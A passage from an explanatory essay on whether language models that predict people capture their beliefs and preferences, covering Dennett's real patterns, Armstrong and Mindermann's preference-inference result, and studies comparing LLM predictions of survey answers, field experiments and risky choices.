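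Dennett argues that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the picture consists of five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions.

The questionnaire with a mostly-yes and a mostly-no group passes this test. Sending one person's answers to 100 questions one by one takes 100 bits. An efficient code based on the two groups takes about 48 bits on average, roughly one to identify the person's group and 47 to mark which of her answers differ from its usual answer. Lowering a model's prediction loss in effect shortens the code, so on Dennett's view a model that predicts people well has captured something real about them.

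The pattern could still be either a belief about vaccines or a habit of agreeing, and Dennett accepts that even further evidence can support two interpretations equally well. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They mostly agree about her beliefs and desires, but their disagreements sometimes lead them to different predictions, from what she will order for dinner to whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when they differ, and their successes follow no regularity that would help either improve. Dennett argues that in that case no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes.

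Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain and that these structures produce the pattern in behaviour, with some noise. If so, Brown's interpretation could match the structures in Ella's head while Jones's did not, however well both predicted her behaviour. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern need not come from an equally orderly process. It might be the combined result of many small events, none of which looks like a belief. He argues that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, but doesn't claim to have proved it wrong.

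Dennett's test also separates real patterns from popular ones. Astrology is a detailed system for interpreting people, and many followers find that it fits, but nobody has got rich by betting on its predictions. To pass the test, a way of describing people has to predict something besides other people's agreement with it. This is a problem for systems that researchers score only on whether their descriptions of people seem right to others.

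### Tea, coffee and the limits of simplicity

A woman who orders tea every morning may want tea and choose well, or she may want coffee and choose badly. A result in Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, implies that nothing she does can rule out the second explanation, even though it sounds absurd.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two parts. A reward function R assigns a value between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and so records what the person wants. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

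p(R) = π.

An observer is assumed to know π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, and has to work out both p and R from that alone.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one step, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any preferences.

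A planner that ignores what a person wants is an odd description of anybody, so a second construction is more interesting. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Someone with exactly the opposite desires and exactly the opposite way of choosing does exactly the same things. For the tea drinker, the possibilities include these:

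| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | Her order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea and picks well | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher value | Tea |
| She wants coffee and picks badly | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower value | Tea |
| She wants neither | 0 | 0 | Orders tea regardless | Tea |

Asking the woman what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always picks badly, she will pick the wrong words too and say she wants tea when she doesn't.

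Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, "take the lower value" is about as simple as "take the higher value", and reversing the sign of every reward takes very little extra code. So the explanation that she wants coffee is about as simple as the explanation that she wants tea, and any account of a real person's desires is about as simple as its exact opposite.

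Simplicity may even favour the wrong kind of explanation. One of the shortest descriptions of a person is that she values nothing and just follows her policy. A believable description has to include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for a bottle of wine, and why it affects what she will pay for chocolates more. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that believable descriptions are longer than empty ones like the first, though they present this as a conjecture.

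One weakness of the result is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true description of the tea drinker is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, and require that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, because whoever designed such a language would already need to know what the tea drinker wanted.

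To conclude that she wants tea, an observer has to assume something about how people choose. The strongest assumption is that she always takes what she values most. A weaker and more common one is that people usually do but sometimes slip, so that the probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of its value V:

p(tea) = e^V(tea) / (e^V(tea) + e^V(coffee)).

Suppose the odds of a person choosing tea over coffee are the exponential of the difference in how much she values them. If she orders tea on 88 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the rest, she values tea more than coffee by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. This assumption allows for occasional mistakes but not persistent ones, so we would infer that someone who always orders the first drink on the menu strongly prefers that drink.

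Observers make similar assumptions about belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for now. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains that an observer can tell the two apart by changing the stakes, because acceptance depends on the stakes and belief responds to evidence. If the 67-year-old woman tells a telephone interviewer that the vaccine is effective, but doesn't say so when she has to decide about her frail husband's injection, she probably never believed it. The test seems good, but it works only if the observer already assumes that believers stay consistent when the stakes change.

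Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and stress that observation alone can't supply them. People largely agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. When the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour, she found systematic differences.

Language models might learn these assumptions from their training text, which contains many remarks about what other people want and the mistakes they make. But making such remarks is also behaviour, so treating them as accurate requires a further assumption.

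The person's inner workings can provide another kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think his cards are even better. The first explanation would be much more plausible if an observer could read the procedure in her head and found that it calculated the odds from the cards and called when she was likely to win. But the observer would have to know which part of the procedure stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

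Every explanation in the table predicts that the woman will place the same order. That is enough for a café owner, but a friend buying her a drink needs to know which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that, like the friend, have to act on a person's preferences as well as predict what that person will do.

### Revealed preference and mentalism in economics

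In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1938, economists infer how a person ranks the options from the person's choices, assuming those choices are rational. If the choices are consistent enough, only one ranking fits them. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the ranking describes anything in the person's mind.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define mentalism as the view that the preferences and beliefs in economic theories are real mental states, and behaviourism as the view that they merely redescribe behaviour. Their main opponents are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. On their view, "she wants tea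 and picks well" and "she wants coffee and picks badly" would be two ways of saying the same thing.

Dietrich and List object that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise use only choices as evidence for a theory about what is in people's minds. They also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists do with electrons. The best theories of economic decisions include things that play the part of beliefs and preferences, so economists should accept that those exist too, at least provisionally.

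The philosopher Daniel Hausman also thinks that beliefs and preferences are real, but as part of everyday reality, like tables and chairs, rather than as hidden entities like electrons. Dietrich and List agree that they are real but think a sceptic would need a stronger argument. Their own argument depends on what the best theories contain. If a system without recognisable preferences forecast choices better than every economic theory, a behaviourist could say that the best account of choice no longer needs preferences, and a mentalist would have to reply that forecasting is not the only aim of a theory.

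An example from Amartya Sen shows why economists might care about what lies behind a choice. A host offers a dinner guest a large, a medium and a small apple. The guest, who would take the largest at home, takes the medium. When the host offers only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest picks medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. The guest isn't confused, though, and the choices could come from a wish to be polite, a wish for the host's approval, or a complicated preference for certain apples in certain company.

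Gul and Pesendorfer would have no reason to choose among explanations that imply the same choices. Dietrich and List think one explanation may be true and the others false, and that economists should look for more evidence. For example, the guest might honestly give the reason when asked, or behave differently when the host is out of the room. If there is no more evidence to find, they recommend the theory that explains the observations without assuming too much or too little.

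That last recommendation conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Simplicity, in their sense, doesn't distinguish a polite guest who chooses sensibly from a rude one who keeps failing to be rude. Dietrich and List also appeal to charity in interpretation, the rule that one shouldn't call people irrational when their behaviour has a sensible reading. Charity excludes the incompetent rude guest, but it is a normative assumption. Mentalists can therefore consistently say that there is a fact about what the guest wants, but they can't establish what it is from behaviour and simplicity alone.

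### What a perfect predictor would know

If a system could predict everything the 67-year-old woman would say or do in any situation, then on Ryle's view its predictions would capture all there is to know about her doubt, but only because they covered her actions as well as her words. Gul and Pesendorfer would say that economists need only predictions of her choices, and that her doubt is irrelevant to their work.

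For Dennett, whether a system that predicts a person's behaviour also identifies her beliefs depends on how it makes the predictions. Her beliefs would be a real pattern in the behaviour it predicted, but a system that calculated the path of every particle in her body could be right every time without identifying that pattern. If two interpretations of her behaviour did equally well, there would be no further fact about which was correct.

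If Putnam is right, she could have a feeling without any tendency to show it, and the system's predictions wouldn't reflect it. Block's argument implies that an observer couldn't tell from even perfect predictions whether the system contained an account of her beliefs or an enormous list of her replies. Dietrich and List would treat the predictions as very good evidence about her reasons, but they would still say that her reasons are something more than the predictions. On Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the system could predict that she would miss her appointment, but it couldn't infer whether she wanted the vaccine without an assumption about how reliably she chooses what she wants.

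## Whether models predict survey answers better than actions

No existing model comes close to predicting everything a person would say and do. Most tests of language models as predictors of people use survey answers, and a model could predict those well but predict actions badly. People don't always do what they say they will, so a model's poor predictions of their actions aren't necessarily caused by its training on text.

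### How far actions follow intentions

When researchers only observe people, intentions and behaviour have an average correlation of 0.53, according to a review cited by McDermott (2016). Differences in intention therefore account for about 28 per cent (0.53²) of the differences in behaviour. This doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour, because habit may explain both. For example, someone who has had a flu vaccine every year for a decade will probably intend to get the next one and then get it.

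Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, used experiments to separate cause from correlation. They collected 47 tests in which researchers had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, and then compared their later behaviour with that of a control group. A common measure for both kinds of change is Cohen's d:

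d = (average with treatment − average without it) / standard deviation.

McDermott reports effects of 0.66 standard deviations on intention and 0.36 on behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the control group, but did more of the behaviour than about 64 per cent.

Behaviour therefore changed a little over half as much as intention. This ratio is an average over many kinds of behaviour, and a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau found a weaker link between intention and behaviour for physical activity. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later summary by Sheeran and Webb, adds that statistical simulations suggest changing people's intentions doesn't guarantee that their behaviour will change.

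Suppose a leaflet raises people's stated intention to get a flu vaccine by 0.66 and actual vaccination by 0.36, and a model predicts the first figure exactly. A health department that used this prediction to forecast vaccinations would expect nearly twice the real effect. To forecast vaccinations, a model would also need to account for how often people forget, run out of time or change their minds.

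### Seventy survey experiments

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict the results of experiments. They assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants in total. The original researchers had preregistered all of the experiments, recording their plans in advance.

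Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would answer in each experimental condition, then calculated predicted effects from those answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

Memory of published results can't explain all of this success, because the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. Well-known open-weight models also produced highly correlated predictions. This helps others check the work, since a company can change or retire a proprietary model without notice, as Bickley points out.

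*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an August 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is an earlier version of the study. It reported a correlation of 0.85 for an archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and 0.90 for unpublished studies.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, even though every prediction is twice the real effect. Similarly, Bickley puts GPT-4's predicted effects at about double the real ones. Such an error doesn't matter to a campaign that only wants to pick the best of several messages, but it could matter a lot to one deciding whether any of them is worth the cost of printing.

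Human forecasters make the same kind of mistake. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a study of forecasts for 100 research projects, found that people overestimate treatment effects on average, though the average forecast is still quite predictive. One possible reason is that forecasters read the message closely, while respondents may skim it. But combining GPT-4's predictions with those of the human forecasters gave better results than using either alone, so the two can't have made all the same errors.

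All of this concerns effects on survey answers. Even when Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify social media content that discourages COVID vaccination, they measured people's intention to get vaccinated rather than whether they got vaccinated.

### From survey experiments to field experiments

The *Nature* study also includes a second archive of 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments aimed at the same outcome. Across their 606 effects, the correlations were lower than in the first archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

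The 2024 working paper covered only nine megastudies, with 346 effects, and reported surveys and field experiments separately. A field experiment records what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they turn up at a clinic. Hewitt and colleagues found that the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects was 0.47 for the survey megastudies and 0.27 for the field experiments. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the predictions accounted for, which was about 22 per cent for the survey effects and 7 per cent for the field effects.

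The two sets of experiments differed in more than their outcomes, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 predicts survey answers better than actions. Fewer of the field treatments were plain text. GPT-4 can be given the exact written message that participants read, but it can only be given a description of a telephone call or a small payment.

The field treatments also differed less from one another in their effects, which lowers a correlation even if the forecasts are just as accurate. If every prediction is the true effect plus an independent error, then

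r = σ / √(σ² + e²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the errors. Suppose that e is 1 percentage point for both kinds of experiment. If the survey effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is 0.95. If the field effects have a standard deviation of half a point, it is 0.45. The model's typical error is the same size in both cases, but it matters more when the treatments are nearly equal and the task is to rank them.

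Experts did no better than GPT-4 on the field experiments. The results may have been hard to predict from the available information, or experts may share the model's weakness, since much of what they know about people comes from studies that record only answers. The comparison therefore can't show whether GPT-4 has particular difficulty predicting actions.

A cleaner test would measure survey answers and actions in the same people after the same treatment. Researchers could give people a leaflet, ask them whether they will get vaccinated, and check the vaccination registry in spring. A model would forecast the leaflet's effect on the answers and on the recorded vaccinations. Researchers could then compare the model's errors with the gap between the two real effects.

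Headline tests come closer to this ideal in one respect, because the treatment is plain text and the outcome is an action. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* uses the Upworthy Research Archive, which contains thousands of tests comparing how often people clicked on different versions of a headline. GPT-4o-mini estimated how often a typical reader would click on each version, and its predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the real treatment effect.

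This result is only loosely comparable with the survey experiments, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model and the researchers asked it for a rate instead of simulating a varied sample of readers. Even so, GPT-4o-mini underestimated the effect on clicks, whereas the models in the *Nature* study overestimated effects. Halving its prediction to correct for the overestimation found in that study would have given less than 20 per cent of the actual effect.

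### Survey answers and economic games

Comparing answers and actions within one study removes some of these differences. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then took each person's role to answer questions from the General Social Survey, fill in a personality questionnaire and play economic games, in which players decide how to share or risk money.

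People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants repeated the tasks two weeks later. The researchers used this to adjust the model's score:

adjusted score = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier responses).

A score of 1 means the model predicted a person's responses as well as the person reproduced them. The scores were 0.85 for the survey, 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for the games. The survey score is based on the share of matching answers, while the other two are based on correlations, so it is fairer to compare personality with the games.

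The lower score for the games fits the idea that actions are harder to predict. Another explanation is that a long interview about someone's life and opinions probably contains more evidence about their personality than about how they would divide money with a stranger. The games are also a limited test of action, because players choose on a screen within minutes and have little chance to forget what they intended to do.

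Results for individuals can be much weaker than this, even for opinions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, did not reproduce those people's views. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested predictions of how individual Serbian participants would react to social media posts. The predictions had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.29, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Liking a post is an action, but it takes very little effort and is much like answering the question "Do you like this?"

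### Attitudes and behaviour in online privacy

Privacy is a good subject for comparing what people say with what they do because people who say they worry about their data often give it away. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SP-ABCBench, from 15 earlier studies of people. Four of its tests concern attitudes, such as how worried people say they are about online data collection. Eleven concern behaviour, and 15 concern coherence, meaning whether answers relate to each other, and to traits such as age, as they did in the original studies.

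In one of the behavioural studies, people who had explicit control over which of their survey answers the researchers would publish disclosed more sensitive information. In another, people received either an anonymous $10 gift card or a traceable $12 one, and both groups tended to keep their card when offered the other. For each study, the model reads descriptions of the situation and a person, then chooses what to do as that person.

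Twelve models, each tested with four ways of describing the simulated people, scored an average of 65.9 out of 100 on attitudes, 56.1 on behaviour and 59.2 on coherence. The attitude and behaviour scores come from different formulas, so the gap between them may not mean that models simulate attitudes better than behaviour.

The attitude score is 100 × (1 − |d|/2), where d is the standardised difference between the simulated and real answers. A score of 65.9 corresponds to a difference of about 0.68. That is as large as the average change in intention in the experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected, so the simulated attitudes were not especially accurate either.

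For behaviour, the formula starts with a ratio, r. If 70 per cent of the simulated people disclose something on a casual website and 50 per cent disclose it on a professional one, r is 1.4. When r is above 1, which means that the effect has the right direction, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100),

up to a maximum of 100. When r is between 0 and 1, the score is 50 × r. The size of the real effect doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

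| Ratio in the simulation | Behaviour score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (wrong direction) | 40 |
| 1 (no effect) | 50 |
| 1.4 | 54 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 10 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 |

If real people disclosed 1.4 times as much on the casual website, a simulation that matched them perfectly would score 54. A simulation that exaggerated the difference to ten times as much would score 75, despite being less accurate. The ten-point gap between attitudes and behaviour therefore isn't evidence that models are worse at predicting behaviour.

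The median behaviour score, 51.5, is more useful. It corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, so in half of the simulated experiments the treatment increased the behaviour by no more than about 15 per cent or changed it in the wrong direction. Models often failed to react to situational details that had affected real people.

The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated people. When they gave each person a general outlook on privacy, the attitude score was 71.9, higher than the behaviour score. When they instead wrote a description for the particular situation being tested, the attitude score fell to 54.5, below the behaviour score of 58.6.

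An experiment on privacy policies shows how this happened. In the original study, people disclosed more when a website displayed a link to its privacy policy. Simulated people with a general outlook gave false information almost every time, with or without the link. Those with tailored descriptions all gave false information without the link, but only 21 out of 100 did so with it. The general descriptions had turned an attitude into a fixed rule of behaviour, even though real people do not always act as they intend.

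The tailored descriptions had the opposite problem with attitudes. When asked how often they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated people chose the highest answer, and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. With the general descriptions, 125 mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder.

Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to weigh convenience, effort and risk as people do in everyday life, partly to counter models' tendency to overestimate how rational people are. In four models, the prompt raised behaviour scores by about 3 points on average and lowered attitude scores by about 2. More capable models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5, for example, scored slightly lower overall with more reasoning than with very little.

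### Smokers and human raters

People may also be bad at predicting what others do, so human forecasters are a useful comparison. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, compared models and human raters on data from four studies of digital health programmes, three about preparing to quit smoking and one about mental well-being.

In one of the smoking studies, a program decided whether to send a user feedback from a human. The model received three facts about the user: how important preparing to quit seemed to them, how confident they felt, and how much they would appreciate the feedback. It then predicted how much effort the user would put into the next activity and how each of the three would change. Human raters made the same predictions from the same information.

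Albers and colleagues used the predictions to train a program that chose the best action for each user, and tested it in a simulation based on the real data. The models' predictions were as useful as the human raters' and more useful than simple baselines. But the models' and raters' predictions were both less useful than real data from users, and the researchers conclude that human behaviour is difficult to predict accurately without such data.

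The five models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, were well behind the best models of the time. A better model might beat the human raters, but two smokers with the same three scores may have very different weeks, and no model could tell them apart from the prompt. The real data also has an advantage because it contains the outcomes that the predictions were meant to replace.

In two of the smoking studies, the main outcome was smokers' rating of their own effort on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who did little may remember doing more, or may not want to admit it. The evidence that models and people both fall short here therefore applies to a mixture of what smokers did and how they rated it.

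Giving the models a few examples of real responses generally improved the results for at least one of the two uses the researchers tested. Results also sometimes differed widely between paraphrases of the same prompt. A researcher with even a little data on what people did could use it as examples and to check the prompt's wording.

### The 276 field experiments

The strongest evidence that models can predict actions comes from Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), who built an automated system that uses a language model to predict the outcomes of field experiments and tested it on 276 of them. *The AI interviewer* reports an accuracy of about 78 per cent. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports the same accuracy for what appears to be another version of the study, in which GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes for 319 published experiments.

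This seems to leave little room for a gap between words and actions. *The AI interviewer* also cites an attempt by Cui and colleagues to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The attempt reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, almost the same figure, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The similar percentages don't mean similar ability, because choosing the right outcome from a list is a different task from reproducing a result with simulated participants.

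An accuracy of 78 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing how well a simple guess would do. Suppose 70 of 100 published experiments found the effect the researchers expected. Someone who always predicted the expected effect would be right 70 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the people in the experiments. That guess wouldn't help anyone choose between two treatments if researchers expected both to work.

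GPT-4 may also have been trained on the results it was asked to predict. Its training text probably included many published economics papers, along with abstracts, lecture notes and news stories about them. If one of these reported that reminders raised savings in a particular experiment, GPT-4 could choose the right outcome by reproducing that result. Its correct answer would then be no evidence that it could predict the outcome of a new experiment.

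Comparing a model's accuracy on experiments published before and after its training ended would help show whether it predicts results or recalls them. Ashokkumar and colleagues made this comparison for survey experiments and found similar accuracy in both groups, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's success with field experiments came entirely from memory. This evidence is indirect, because a model might predict new survey answers but still rely on memory for actions.

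The model's errors don't settle the question either. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that the model was less accurate for studies on gender and for non-Western settings. Its training data may have included fewer papers about such experiments, or less text by and about their participants, and either would produce this pattern.

### From a predicted answer to a predicted action

A forecaster can predict what people will do without treating their survey answers as the forecast. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes the percentage of likely voters who would vote for a candidate today from the number of ballots the candidate will receive. The percentage is an estimate of something psychological and vague, while the number of ballots is a count that will exist after the election. Recht, who is sceptical of simulated respondents, points out that nobody has to talk to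 people to predict an election. A forecaster can use any model that predicts the count.

For vaccination, one such method is to predict how many people will say they are willing and multiply by the share of willing people who usually get vaccinated. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70 per cent of older adults will say they are willing. In the Henan study, fewer than one in ten of the willing got the vaccine, so the forecast would be about 7 per cent vaccinated, ignoring anyone who said no but got vaccinated anyway. With the American figure of just over half, it would be more than 35 per cent. The predicted survey answer is the same in both cases, and almost all the uncertainty is in the share of willing people who get vaccinated, which comes from vaccination records.

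## Whether models predict real people or people's picture of each other

The friends of the 67-year-old woman were sure that she would get her flu vaccine, but she didn't. People write a great deal about what others will do and why, so a model trained on text could have learned their shared theory of human behaviour instead of how people act or what they think. Such a model would agree with people's predictions about each other even when those predictions were wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often judge a simulation by whether it seems human to them. This test can't detect the problem, because the researchers hold the same theory as the model.

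### From goals to choices and back

Forward inference goes from a person's goals and beliefs to a choice. If the woman wants to stay well and thinks the vaccine works, she will probably get it. Inverse inference goes from a choice to the goals behind it. If she walks past the clinic, perhaps she doesn't want the vaccine. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(goals | choice) ∝ p(choice | goals) × p(goals),

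where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is a forward prediction, so someone with a wrong idea of how goals lead to choices will also tend to misread people's goals.

Suppose people can choose between a certain $50 and a gamble that pays $110 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × $110 = $55, so a rational-choice model, which assumes people choose the option with the highest expected value, predicts that everyone will gamble. If only 40 per cent do (a figure chosen for illustration), the prediction is 60 percentage points too high. Someone who knew nothing about people and guessed 50 per cent would be off by only 10 points.

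Predictions of change can be badly wrong too. If the certain payment rises to $56, the rational-choice forecast falls from 100 per cent to zero, while the real share might fall only from 40 per cent to 35. But an organiser who only wanted to budget for the original payouts could safely use the forecast, which gives an average of $55 per person, while the real average would be 0.4 × $55 + 0.6 × $50 = $52.

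When inferring people's goals from their choices, a forecaster who is certain that people maximise their expected winnings can't explain why anyone takes the $50. The forecaster has to suppose some other goal, such as paying a bill due tomorrow, even though the person may just have misjudged the odds.

### Predicting choices in 9,831 gambles

Liu and colleagues took 9,831 problems of this kind from choices13k, a dataset that records how people chose between pairs of gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The researchers tested five models on three tasks: predicting one person's choice, predicting the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and choosing as a participant would. They tested Claude 3 Opus only on the first task because of cost. The models either answered directly or first reasoned step by step in writing.

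The table gives the correlations for the first task. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational-choice model.

| Model | With rational choice, direct answer | With rational choice, after reasoning | With real choices, direct answer | With real choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
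| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always take the option with the higher expected value. The results were similar when it chose as a participant. Asking it for percentages lowered its average squared error from 0.16 to 0.13, but those predictions still correlated at 0.85 with rational choice.

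Although the reasoned predictions were too rational, they correlated more strongly with real choices than the direct predictions did in all four models that the researchers tested both ways, probably because expected value does influence people. The 0.48 for people may be somewhat low, because GPT-4o's reasoned predictions matched people much better than the rational-choice model's did, even though the two sets of predictions differed on only about 3 per cent of problems.

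A more serious problem is that the prompt said the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that took this literally would calculate expected values, regardless of what it had learned about people.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose. With reasoning, its predictions for the monkey had a correlation of 0.87 with rational choice, compared with about 0.97 for men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions were also closer to real human choices (a correlation of 0.63, compared with about 0.54). GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational behaviour, but it didn't when the prompt described a person.

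### Inferring what people like

For the inverse task, Liu and colleagues used a 2017 experiment by Jern and others, in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Someone who takes a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four sweets of other colours probably likes black sweets very much, but taking the only bag on offer is no evidence of a preference. In another version, the items were electric shocks, so taking one shock to avoid four is weak evidence of which shock a person minds least.

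The models compared the 47 choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into rankings. After reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for the sweets correlated at 0.97 with people's. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with a theory that choosers are usually rational but sometimes make mistakes. For the shocks, GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with any rational theory's (0.74 at most).

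Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have adopted people's expectation that others act rationally. The inverse task supports this, but GPT-4o and people may have agreed on the rankings for a simpler reason. The rankings depend mostly on what the chooser gave up, so each could have worked them out from the rules of the task.

For the gambles, the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't ask people to forecast each other's choices. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to lean the same way they do, but less strongly. If 40 per cent of people take the gamble, people might guess that 45 per cent do. After reasoning, GPT-4o would probably answer that everyone takes it, which is further from the truth than people's guess.

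That suggests the model may instead work out the best choice and give it as the forecast. People's own forecasts for the 9,831 problems would help test this. If GPT-4o's predictions were much more rational than those forecasts, it couldn't simply have learned people's theory of each other. The study of climate attitudes gives another reason to doubt that models have learned this theory, since the four models it tested were poor at estimating what people believed about others' willingness to pay.

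### Newer models and risky choices

All five of these models are now old. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans on choices between gambles. The models made their own choices instead of predicting people's, but Liu and colleagues had found that both methods gave similar results.

GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers train to reason at length before answering, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with a chooser who always maximises expected value. For leading conversational models such as GPT-4.1, that correlation was below 0.5. No leading model of either kind had a correlation above 0.42 with people. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen partly because people depart from expected value on them, so the figures probably exaggerate the usual gap.

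The conversational models were less rational but only slightly more like people. For example, the order of the two options strongly affected the models' choices but had little effect on people's.

More recent models still mostly follow expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, found that GPT-5.2 took 99 per cent of gambles worth more than the sure option and 3 per cent of those worth less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84 and 11 per cent.

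The newest models show some caution, especially when the stakes are high. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that a chooser would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5, it rose from about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes to about 15 per cent when the expected value was $10 million. At a 5 per cent premium, a gamble with an expected value of $55 is worth about $52, so Opus 5 would choose it over a certain $50. If both amounts were scaled up so that the gamble's expected value was $10 million, the gamble would be worth only about $8.5 million to Opus 5, so it would take the certain payment of $9.1 million.

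The study suggests that such models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data. But a model's own caution doesn't show how cautious it would predict people to be.

### Why the predictions are too rational

Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text may be part of the cause. People revise books, news articles and blog posts before publishing them, which removes many of their mistakes, so a model trained on the published text might underestimate how often people make mistakes. If this were the main cause, base models should have the problem too, because they learn only by predicting text.

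Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that base models predict people better than the chatbots developers make from them. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was an English word and another if it wasn't. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's actual response.

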